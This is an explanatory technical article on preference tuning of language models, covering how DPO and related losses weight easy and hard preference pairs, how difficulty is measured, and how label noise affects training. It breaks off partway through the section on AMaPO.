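# Which training examples drive preference tuning: easy pairs, hard pairs and the gradient each receives

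## What is preference tuning, and what makes a pair easy or hard?

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training that makes the model more likely to give answers people prefer. It usually follows pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A person or a program judged the chosen response to be the better of the two. Public datasets range from a few thousand pairs to several hundred thousand.

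Some pairs change the model more than others, and researchers disagree about which. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a model improved more when trained on pairs with a clear winner than on close calls. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) trained on only the closest tenth of the pairs and got better results than with the full dataset in about two thirds of their comparisons. The two teams defined a close call differently. Pang's team used a judge's ratings of the two responses, and Qi's team used the probabilities that an already tuned model assigns to them.

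### Who labels the pairs

In the original recipe, a model that has been through SFT writes two responses to a prompt, and a human labeller marks the preferred one. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so many datasets now use a judge model, a strong language model instructed to grade responses. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts, drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

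A reward model can do the same job. This is a network trained on earlier comparisons to give any response a single score that predicts how much people would like it. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, sampled five responses per prompt from the model they were about to tune, scored them with a reward model, and paired the highest scorer (chosen) with the lowest (rejected). The LLM-jp-4 developers followed the same rule with a judge model and four responses per prompt (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). They also discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model would not simply learn to write longer responses. Pairing the best response with the worst favours wide differences, so it leaves out many close pairs.

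### From a comparison to a training signal

Training on comparisons requires an assumption about how preferences arise. Most of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests that can also rank sports teams from their match results. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward, and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

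$$P(\text{response 1 beats response 2}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The older way to use this formula is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, adjusting its scores to make the choices recorded in the dataset as probable as possible. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to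 what it learned from. The strength of this penalty is called beta ($\beta$).

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) replaces both steps with a single loss, a number that training tries to make small. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF problem has an exact solution. Take the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before tuning; multiply the probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$; then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that recipe for the reward gives

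$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the tuned model assigns to that response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the DPO loss, which for a single pair is

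$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big)$$

with

$$g_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x), \qquad g_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

The subscripts $w$ and $l$, for winning and losing, mark the chosen and rejected responses. Each $g$ is the increase in that response's log-probability from its value under the reference model. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, called the policy, and $\theta$ is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured from their probabilities under the reference model.

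Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that a large beta keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small one leaves it free to move. Inside the loss, beta sets how much reward a change in log-probability is worth. At a beta of 0.1, the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses has to grow by 10 to count as a reward lead of 1. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a beta of 0.01, which means the gap has to grow by 100 for the same lead.

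The loss has no term for how much better the chosen response was. It has the same form for a pair that a judge scored 9 and 2 as for a pair scored 7 and 6.5. Any difference in how the two pairs affect the model comes from the text of the responses and the state of the model.

That effect comes through the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Each training step moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A pair "receives gradient" when it contributes noticeably to that step. Under DPO, a pair contributes very little once its chosen response has gained a wide lead over the rejected one.

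### Six measures of difficulty

The simplest measure of difficulty is the score gap, the difference between the scores that an outside judge or reward model gives the chosen and rejected responses. Pairs with a small gap count as hard. Pang and colleagues favour this measure because the scores come with the dataset and need no further computation. They report that about half the pairs in two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and the much smaller Argilla-7k, have a gap below 1.0. With a cut-off of 0.5, only 7,387 of roughly 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs are hard, so the size of the hard group depends heavily on the cut-off.

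The implicit margin comes from the model itself and is the quantity inside the logistic function in the DPO loss. It equals beta times the increase in the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses relative to the reference model. Papers also call it the reward margin or the implicit reward gap. When tuning starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has an implicit margin of zero. The margin therefore cannot rank pairs for a model that has not begun training. Qi and colleagues avoid this problem by computing it with a different model that has already had preference tuning, along with that model's earlier checkpoint. They keep the sign, so the pairs that the tuned model orders wrongly count as the hardest. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, take the absolute value instead,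 so they treat a margin of −5 the same as a margin of +5.

The policy margin leaves out the reference model and measures only the gap between the current model's log-probabilities for the two responses. It shows which response the model now gives a higher probability, whether or not tuning caused the difference. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) average the log-probabilities over each response's tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) so that long responses do not score lower merely because of their length. They call the quarter of pairs with the lowest margins hard and the quarter with the highest margins easy.

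Gao and colleagues measure difficulty in two ways, both using pairs that the model has not trained on. The first is a pair's learned step, the training step after which its implicit margin stays above a threshold (0.4 in their experiments) for the rest of the run. Harder pairs have later learned steps. Finding the learned step requires testing the model after every update, so for whole datasets they use validation loss instead. They split the data in half, tune a model on each half, and compute each model's DPO loss on the pairs in the other half. They repeat the split three times and average the losses. A high validation loss means that what the model learned from other pairs does not carry over to this one. Rankings by learned step and by validation loss have a correlation above 0.92.

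Prompt difficulty is how hard the question is, regardless of how much the responses differ. Xiao and colleagues sample ten responses from the model and score them with a reward model, treating prompts with a low mean score as hard. When they asked GPT-4o to rate 200 prompts from each quarter of the ranking, its ratings fell in the same quarter more than 85% of the time. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, had a judge model rate prompts on a scale from very easy to very hard. By either measure, a hard prompt can still produce a pair in which one response is clearly better, for instance when one of several attempts at a difficult sum happens to be right.

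An invented pair shows how far the measures can diverge. A user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. The chosen response is "About ten minutes in boiling water. Then put the egg in cold water so that it stops cooking." The rejected response is "Only about three minutes." A judge scores them 9 and 2 out of 10. Suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −30 to the chosen response, which has 20 tokens, and −12 to the rejected one, which has 5. After tuning on other pairs with a beta of 0.1, the log-probabilities are −28 and −13.

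| Measure | Value for the egg pair | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 9 − 2 = 7 | Easy |
| Implicit margin | 0.1 × (−15 + 18) = 0.3 | Hard: tuning has barely moved it |
| Policy margin, whole response | −28 + 13 = −15 | Hard: the wrong answer is more probable |
| Policy margin, per token | −1.4 + 2.6 = 1.2 | Easy |
| Validation loss | 0.55, from 0.69 before tuning | Hard, if most other pairs have fallen further |
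| Learned step | Not reached (0.3 is below 0.4) | Hard so far |
| Prompt difficulty | High mean reward, if the model usually answers egg questions well | Easy |

The two versions of the policy margin give different results only because the answers differ in length. Each extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability, and the good answer has four times as many tokens as the bad one.

### Subtle differences, wrong labels and misleading pairs

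"Hard" also covers pairs that are difficult for unrelated reasons. One is that the difference between the two answers is real but subtle. If the rejected answer had also given ten minutes and only left out the cold water, the label would be right and the model could learn a little from the pair, but both a judge and a model might struggle to tell the answers apart.

A pair can also be hard because its label is wrong. If a labeller had marked three minutes as the better answer in the egg example, the pair would push the model towards the wrong answer, and it would be hard for a model that already favoured the right one. Huang and colleagues report a real case in which a reward model preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2 points, while the language model's implicit margin was −5.5, in favour of the correct answer that the dataset had labelled rejected. This pair is very easy by score gap but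 extremely hard by signed implicit margin, so anyone who uses signed implicit margin to select hard pairs risks collecting mislabelled ones.

Label noise, meaning wrong or arbitrary labels, may be common. Djuhera and colleagues scored four general-purpose datasets, including UltraFeedback, with an independent reward model, which agreed with the recorded order in only 70–80% of pairs. The 20–30% disagreement overstates the label errors by an unknown amount, because the reward model also makes mistakes and some pairs contain two nearly identical responses. *Less is More* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a wide score gap offers some protection, because random error in the scores seldom reverses a large difference.

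Most pairs with high validation loss do not seem to be mislabeled. Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of Argilla-7k, and training on those pairs still lowered performance. If most of the labels had been wrong, flipping them should have helped. A minority could still be wrong, because flipping the whole block would also have spoiled the correct labels. The test also used a dataset that is cleaner than most.

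The remaining case is the adversarial pair, in which someone has deliberately written the worse response to look better to a superficial judge. For example, the three-minute answer might come with a confident, neatly formatted paragraph on how egg proteins set. The responses differ greatly in quality, and anyone who checks can tell which is better. The score gap depends on the judge. A careful judge scores the better response much higher, while a hasty one prefers the wrong answer. If the hasty judge is also the labeller, the pair enters the dataset with the wrong label.

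### Datasets and tests

A handful of datasets supply most of the pairs in these experiments.

- UltraFeedback usually appears in a "binarized" form, which reduces the four scored responses per prompt to one chosen and one rejected.
- Argilla-7k (in full, argilla-dpo-mix-7k) holds about 7,000 pairs and has a reputation for high quality.
- HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, contains human comparisons, with separate subsets for helpfulness and harmlessness.
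- Skywork is a synthetic preference dataset that Qi and colleagues use; a family of reward models has the same name, and Xiao and colleagues label their pairs with one of them.

The tests measure either the tuned model or the reward model.

- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts. A judge compares the model's answer to each with a stored answer from GPT-4-Turbo, and the share of wins is the win rate. A length-controlled version corrects for judges' liking for long answers.
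- Arena-Hard is another set of open-ended prompts on which a judge model compares answers and reports a win rate.
- RewardBench tests reward models, by whether they score the better of two responses higher.

Results on AlpacaEval 2 are not always comparable between papers, because the judge varies. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports win rates with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Gao and colleagues used a reward model, ArmoRM, as the judge in their experiments on difficulty, and used the benchmark's own procedure for their final comparisons.

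## How strongly does each pair pull on the model under the DPO loss?

Each pair pulls on the model through its gradient, which under DPO is the product of three factors: beta, a weight between 0 and 1, and the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. The weight depends only on the pair's implicit margin, while the difference depends on the text of the responses and the model's current parameters.

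### The gradient for one pair

The implicit margin is $m = \beta\,(g_w - g_l)$, where each $g$ is again a response's gain in log-probability over the reference model. The loss on one pair is $\ell = -\log \sigma(m)$.

The parameters $\theta$ affect the loss only through $m$, so the derivative splits into two steps. The first is how fast the loss changes with the margin. The logistic function has the derivative $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, and $1-\sigma(m)$ equals $\sigma(-m)$, which gives

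$$\frac{d\ell}{dm} = -\frac{\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)}{\sigma(m)} = -\sigma(-m)$$

The second step is how fast the margin changes with the parameters. The reference log-probabilities inside $g_w$ and $g_l$ never change, so they have no gradient and drop out:

$$\nabla_\theta m = \beta\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Multiplying the two results gives the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived:

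$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two, the chosen response can lose probability during training, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

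The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the gradient weight. In the Bradley-Terry model, the implicit rewards give the recorded label probability $\sigma(m)$ and the opposite label probability $\sigma(-m)$. Other training objectives replace this weight with a different function of the margin.

| Implicit margin $m$ | Change in log-probability gap at $\beta = 0.1$ | Gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
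| −4 | −40 | 0.982 | 4.018 |
| −2 | −20 | 0.881 | 2.127 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 2 | +20 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 4 | +40 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Each pair starts with a weight of one half, which can at most double as its implicit margin falls but can shrink almost to zero as the margin grows. Hard pairs therefore come to dominate mainly because the other pairs lose weight. This is also a reason to select pairs with a small implicit margin, as Qi and colleagues do.

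### Every pair starts at one half

Every implicit margin is zero when tuning starts, so every pair has a weight of one half. This weight ignores the score gap, which *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), a paper on image generators, illustrates with four outputs scored 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. The first beats the second by 0.8 and the third beats the fourth by 0.02, but both pairs start with the same weight.

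Measurements support the common starting factor. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with four values of beta between 0.0005 and 0.01 and recorded the average gradient size at the first logged step. At a margin of zero, the gradient is $\beta/2$ times the difference between the response gradients, so the measured size divided by beta should be the same in every run. The results agreed to within about 2%. They are averages over batches of pairs, so they do not check the factor for each pair separately.

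Differences in weight appear only during training, and beta affects how soon. In two of Kruzhilov's runs, one pass through the data widened the average log-probability gap on held-out pairs by about 21 nats at a beta of 0.0025 and by about 13 nats at a beta of 0.075. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so a response that leads by 1 nat is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.) Multiplying by beta gives margins of 0.05 and 1.0, which correspond to weights of 0.49 and 0.27, so a typical pair at the smaller beta still had almost all its starting weight.

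Some pipelines reset all pairs to equal weight several times. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that runs DPO in rounds. Each round collects new responses from the current model and makes that model the new reference, which resets all margins to zero. The method also reuses some pairs from earlier rounds, and these start again at a weight of one half even if the model had already separated their two responses widely. Tsai and colleagues contrast this with an online version of DPO that keeps its first reference model throughout, so the margins carry over.

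### The weight follows the change since the reference model

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the weight as largest when the model currently prefers the wrong answer, and *DPO Demo*, an interactive teaching page, describes it similarly. This is correct if "prefers" means that the wrong answer has the higher implicit reward, but it can be wrong if it means that the model is more likely to write that answer.

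Rearranging the margin makes the difference visible. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) groups the terms by model instead of by response:

$$m = \beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\Delta_\theta$ is the policy margin, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same gap under the reference model. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the rejected response's log-probability under the reference model is 30 nats higher than the chosen response's. Training starts with both gaps at −30, so the implicit margin is 0 and the weight is 0.5. If the chosen response then gains 20 nats relative to the rejected one, the policy margin becomes −10 and the implicit margin becomes $0.1 \times (-10 + 30) = 2$. The weight has fallen to 0.119, but the rejected response is still 10 nats ahead under the policy, or about 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one.

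A pair's weight can also rise while the model still ranks the two responses correctly. This happens, for example, if the reference model favours the chosen response by 30 nats and training on other pairs cuts that lead to 10.

| Gap under the reference model | Gap under the policy | Implicit margin | Weight | More probable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | −30 | 0 | 0.5 | Rejected |
| −30 | −10 | 2 | 0.119 | Rejected |
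| −30 | 0 | 3 | 0.047 | Neither |
| +30 | +30 | 0 | 0.5 | Chosen |
| +30 | +10 | −2 | 0.881 | Chosen |

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) states that DPO approximates a ranking loss whose target is the reference model's gap. When that gap is negative, the target is too, so a policy can reach a low loss while the rejected response remains more probable than the chosen one. A large negative gap can come from a difference in length rather than from the reference model misjudging quality. In the boiled-egg example, the gap was −18 largely because the good answer was four times as long.

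### Wrong labels keep the largest weights

Suppose a dataset's labels favour the correct answer in all but a few pairs, whose labels are swapped. Training on the correctly labelled pairs makes the model favour correct answers in the swapped pairs too, so the swapped pairs' margins become negative. As the weights of the correctly labelled pairs fall towards 0, those of the swapped pairs rise towards 1. A pair's weights under the two possible labellings add up to 1. After tuning on other pairs, the egg pair had a margin of 0.3 and therefore a weight of 0.43; with its labels swapped, the weight would be 0.57.

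A small share of wrong labels can account for much of the total weight late in training. If 10% of pairs are mislabelled, and the correct pairs have a margin of 2 while the mislabelled pairs have a margin of −2, the mislabelled pairs make up 45% of the total weight. With margins of 4 and −4, they make up 86%. These figures assume that the model does not memorise the wrong labels. If it trains on the same data enough times to memorise them, the margins of the mislabelled pairs turn positive and their weights fall as well.

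A useful hard pair and a mislabelled pair with the same margin get the same weight. A large weight also does not ensure that the model will rank the pair correctly after training. *FocalPO* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that DPO does not learn to correct the pairs it ranks wrongly, even though it gives them more weight.

### What happened without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues argued in the original 2023 DPO paper that the weight was necessary. They compared DPO with an older method called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, but does not reduce a pair's weight as the gap between the two grows. They included it in a small experiment on film reviews, but left it out of their summarisation and dialogue experiments because its output there was mostly meaningless. The two Reddit summaries they printed from it consist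 largely of the word "when" repeated.

The formula suggests that this happens because a loss with a constant weight has no lower limit. The model can always reduce it by making the rejected response less probable. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, so well-separated pairs have little effect on the model. The comparison removed both this shrinking and the extra weight on misordered pairs. It is evidence that a constant weight can ruin a model, but it does not show that the extra weight helps.

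A constant weight may not always be so destructive. Kruzhilov rescaled the DPO loss so that it has a sensible limit as beta goes to zero, where every pair keeps a weight of one half throughout training. Runs at this limit were less stable than any with a positive beta, but they still learned to separate held-out pairs. The damage probably depends on the learning rate and the length of the run.

### Size and direction

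Two pairs with equal weights can still pull on the model with very different strength, because the weight multiplies the difference between the log-probability gradients of the two responses in each pair. That difference can be small because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and the terms for any opening words the responses share are identical and cancel. After the first differing word, the terms cancel only in part.

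Suppose two summaries differ in a single adjective and their gradient difference has length 5, while two unrelated summaries have a gradient difference of length 50. With a beta of 0.1, the near-identical pair at a weight of 0.9 has a gradient of length $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 5 = 0.45$. The unrelated pair has a weight of only 0.2, but its gradient has length $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 50 = 1.0$, more than twice as long.

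Two pairs can both start with a weight of one half and still push the model in different directions. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task whose correct solution is `max(xs)`, the largest number in a list. One wrong solution is `min(xs)`, and training against it pushes the model towards choosing the maximum over the minimum. Another is `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only when every number is negative. It already selects the maximum, so training against it teaches the model only to leave out the zero.

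Their experiments changed the rejected responses but kept the prompts, chosen responses and training settings the same. The tuned 14-billion-parameter model solved 59.73% of held-out coding problems, averaged over four attempts, when the rejected responses were wrong answers from the original model of that size, and 63.28% when they were wrong answers from a 1-billion-parameter model. Every pair's weight began at one half in both runs, so the starting weights cannot explain the gap. Cai and colleagues attribute it to more useful contrasts, based on a simplified, linear model of DPO. They could not directly measure the directions, and the weights may also have diverged later in training.

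### How pairs combine in a batch

The model does not take a separate step for each pair. It averages the gradients over a batch of $B$ pairs:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{batch}} = -\frac{\beta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \sigma(-m_i)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the gradient difference for pair $i$. Pairs that point the same way add up, and pairs that point in opposite directions cancel. If one pair favours a short answer and another favours a long one, each may have a large gradient of its own and yet together they may barely move the model. In Cai and colleagues' analysis, if a quarter of the movement produced by a set of rejected responses points away from better performance, only half of the total survives as net progress. At one half, nothing survives.

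For the same reason, the gradient size in a training log is weak evidence about the typical pair. A small value may come from many small gradients that point the same way or from large ones that partly cancel. Kruzhilov estimated the length of the batch-averaged gradient difference with beta and the weights divided out. At a beta of 0.075, this length grew from about 240 to 370 during the first pass through the data, which offset much of the fall in the weights.

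### What clipping and Adam do to the raw sizes

The optimiser, which turns gradients into parameter changes, also changes the size of each pair's pull. Gradient clipping sets a maximum length for the batch gradient and scales down any that exceeds it. This shrinks every pair's contribution by the same factor, so the relative contributions stay the same. But a single pair with a very large gradient can trigger clipping, and the other pairs in the batch then count for less than they would have in an unclipped batch.

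Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of the gradient's square, then divides the first by the square root of the second. Doubling every gradient therefore barely changes the step. Beta multiplies every gradient in the DPO loss, so its effect as a multiplier nearly cancels out. Kruzhilov calculates that this holds throughout the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. It fails only when beta is extremely small, around 0.00001 at the start of one run, because the small constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero then matters.

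Similarly, if all the weights drifted from 0.5 to 0.1 together, Adam would make up for most of the decline. A pair's lasting influence therefore depends on its weight relative to the other pairs used at around the same time. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, an optimiser that also divides by a running average of gradient size. They raised the learning rate gradually over the first 150 steps, so the updates were smallest while the weights were still close to equal.

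Plain gradient descent makes no such correction, so a larger beta has two opposing effects. It strengthens every pair's initial pull but makes each pair's weight fall sooner. With plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, Kruzhilov's models moved furthest from the reference at a beta of 0.002, less far at 0.01, and hardly at all at the smallest values. This may be why Lambert's lecture associates a large beta with staying close to the reference model, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* associates it with aggressive movement.

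### Preference variance

The gradient formula describes pairs that already exist. Before anyone labels a pair, it would be useful to know which prompts are likely to yield strong gradients. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, propose a measure for this. They draw pairs of responses to a prompt from the model, compute the probability that the first beats the second, and take the variance of that probability:

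$$\text{PVar}_\theta[x] = \text{Var}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\sigma(\hat r(x, y_1) - \hat r(x, y_2))\big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The variance is near zero if all the responses are about equally good, as they might be for "Are you an AI assistant?". It approaches its maximum of 0.25 when most comparisons have a clear winner. Guo and colleagues state that the length of a prompt's DPO gradient cannot exceed

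$$C(x,\theta)\cdot \text{PVar}_\theta[x]^{1/3}$$

where $C$ depends on beta, the maximum response length and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. Because of the cube root, the variance has to fall by a factor of eight to halve the limit. Their proof separates comparisons with a probability near one half from the more decisive ones. It limits the contribution of the first group directly, and uses the variance to limit how common the second group can be.

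The result seems to conflict with the single-pair formula at the start of training. All implicit rewards are zero, so every preference probability is one half and the variance is zero, which makes the upper limit on the gradient zero. Yet a labelled pair has a weight of one half and usually a gradient well above zero. The two agree only if the contributions from a prompt's pairs cancel on average, as they would if either response in a pair were equally likely to be labelled as preferred.

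In practice, Guo and colleagues replace the implicit rewards with scores from a fixed reward model. A second theorem covers this version by adding error terms to the variance. One of them is twice the largest difference between the implicit rewards and the reward model's scores. At the start of training, the implicit rewards are zero, so this difference is as large as the scores themselves and can easily exceed the maximum variance of 0.25. The theorem therefore gives little reason to rank prompts this way, and the support for doing so comes mostly from the experiments.

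For the main experiment, they sampled five responses per prompt, computed the variance for each prompt, and trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were as follows.

| Model | Prompts from | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
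| Llama 3.1 8B | Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The top half beat a random half every time, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. Its training loss also fell faster, which is only indirect evidence of larger gradients. A simpler possible explanation is that high-variance prompts also supplied pairs with wide score gaps, because the chosen and rejected responses were the ones with the highest and lowest rewards.

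To separate the two explanations, Guo and colleagues compared their method, selecting prompts by variance, with selecting the prompts that had the widest reward gap. Across two datasets and three sizes of reward model, selection by variance scored 0.4 to 2.1 points higher in all six comparisons. But in two of them, training on the half with the *lowest* variance also scored higher than training on the half with the widest gaps, which suggests that differences of this size are partly noise.

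They also trained Llama on the tenth of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance, using the dataset's original labels, which they describe as human although the scores in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4. The length-controlled win rate rose from 24.8% before tuning to 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for training on the full dataset. Without the length correction, the two tuned models were much closer, at 37.0% and 36.4%, a difference of about five of the 805 test prompts. They did not train on a random tenth of the data, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the choice of prompts and how much from training on fewer of them.

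## How do other training objectives change which pairs count?

DPO's gradient weight comes from the logistic function in its loss, so a loss with a different shape gives the same pairs different weights. The table compares four shapes. Here $m$ is the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, as each loss measures it, and the weight is how strongly the loss pushes $m$ up. The weights omit constant factors such as beta, which Adam mostly cancels. The formulas for DPO, IPO and SimPO follow Kruzhilov, who compares the gradients of eleven objectives. The numbers assume that any adjustable target is 1.

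| Loss | Form of the lead $m$ | Weight | $m=-2$ | $m=0$ | $m=0.5$ | $m=2$ | $m=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Implicit margin | $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Hinge loss (SLiC) | Policy margin | 1 below the target, 0 above it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared loss (IPO) | Implicit margin | $1-2m$ | 5 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −7 |
| Target margin (ODPO, SimPO) | Implicit margin (ODPO); beta times the per-token policy margin (SimPO) | $\sigma(\gamma-m)$ | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

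### Where the weights reach zero or change sign

In DPO, a pair's weight falls toward zero as the policy's gap grows, but it always stays positive. A larger beta makes it fall sooner. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* proves that the DPO loss, divided by beta, approaches a hinge loss as beta becomes very large. In this limit, a pair keeps its full weight until the policy's gap passes the reference model's, and has none afterwards.

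**Hinge loss** is $\max(0, \delta - m)$, where $\delta$ is the target for $m$. A pair just short of the target has the same weight as one that the model gets badly wrong. SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) applies this loss to the model's own log-probabilities, without a reference model or beta. In the boiled-egg example, the short wrong answer began 18 nats ahead, so the pair would keep its full weight until the long correct answer led by $\delta$.

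**Squared loss.** IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) minimises $(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, where $h$ is how much the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses has grown since the reference model. A pair's weight falls linearly as $h$ grows and reaches zero when the implicit margin, $\beta h$, is one half. Beyond that point the weight is negative, so training shrinks the gap. The target for $h$ is 5 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 50 nats at 0.01. A smaller beta also makes the initial gradient stronger in IPO but weaker in DPO.

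*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) explains why IPO has a fixed target. If all the labels for a pair agree, as they must when there is only one, an infinite difference in reward fits them best, so DPO keeps widening the gap. IPO stops at an implicit margin of one half, which corresponds to a 62% chance that the preferred response wins. It uses this target for every pair, whether the comparison is clear or close.

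The weight in IPO follows a straight line with no upper limit, so IPO is more exposed to wrong labels than DPO at the same margins. If 10% of pairs are mislabelled with a margin of −0.4 and the rest have a margin of 0.4, the mislabelled pairs make up 14% of the total weight under DPO and 50% under IPO.

**Target margin.** Subtracting a target $\gamma$ from the margin inside DPO's logistic function means that a pair's weight falls to one half when its margin reaches $\gamma$, rather than zero. The weight never reaches zero or changes sign. ODPO (DPO with an offset) subtracts the target from DPO's implicit margin. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) drops the reference model and subtracts the target from beta times the difference in average log-probability per token.

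SimPO has no reference model, so pairs no longer start with equal weights. Before tuning, the correct egg answer leads by 0.9 nats per token. With $\beta = 2$ and a target margin of $\gamma = 1$, its SimPO margin is 1.8 and its weight is 0.31. If the labels were swapped, the weight would be 0.94. A larger $\beta$ sharpens these differences and lowers $\gamma/\beta$, the per-token lead at which the weight is one half.

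*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2026) compared these losses on two models, each in two versions. The "Base" versions had only SFT before preference tuning, and the "Instruct" versions were the developers' released chat models. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last row is the method the paper proposes.

| Loss | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct |
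|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 40.3% | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SLiC | 12.3% | 26.9% | 10.9% | 24.1% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 35.6% | 11.8% | 20.3% |
| SimPO | 22.0% | 44.7% | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| AMaPO | 26.4% | 46.1% | 24.3% | 34.5% |

SimPO beat DPO in all four settings, and DPO beat IPO and SLiC. The weight curve may not explain these results, because SimPO also corrects for length and removes the reference model.

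### Methods that give hard pairs more weight

Deng and colleagues argue that existing losses spend too much gradient on pairs the model already ranks correctly and too little on those it ranks wrongly. AMaPO (Adaptive Margin-attached Preference Optimization) keeps SimPO's length-corrected margin, written $s$ below, but gives each pair its own target. It first compares the pair with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $d$ of the margins in its batch:

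$$\gamma = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\mu - s}{d}\,\mu\right)$$

The target is $\beta e^{\gamma}$ if $\gamma$ is above zero, and zero otherwise. The pair's weight is then $\sigma(\text{target} - s)$.

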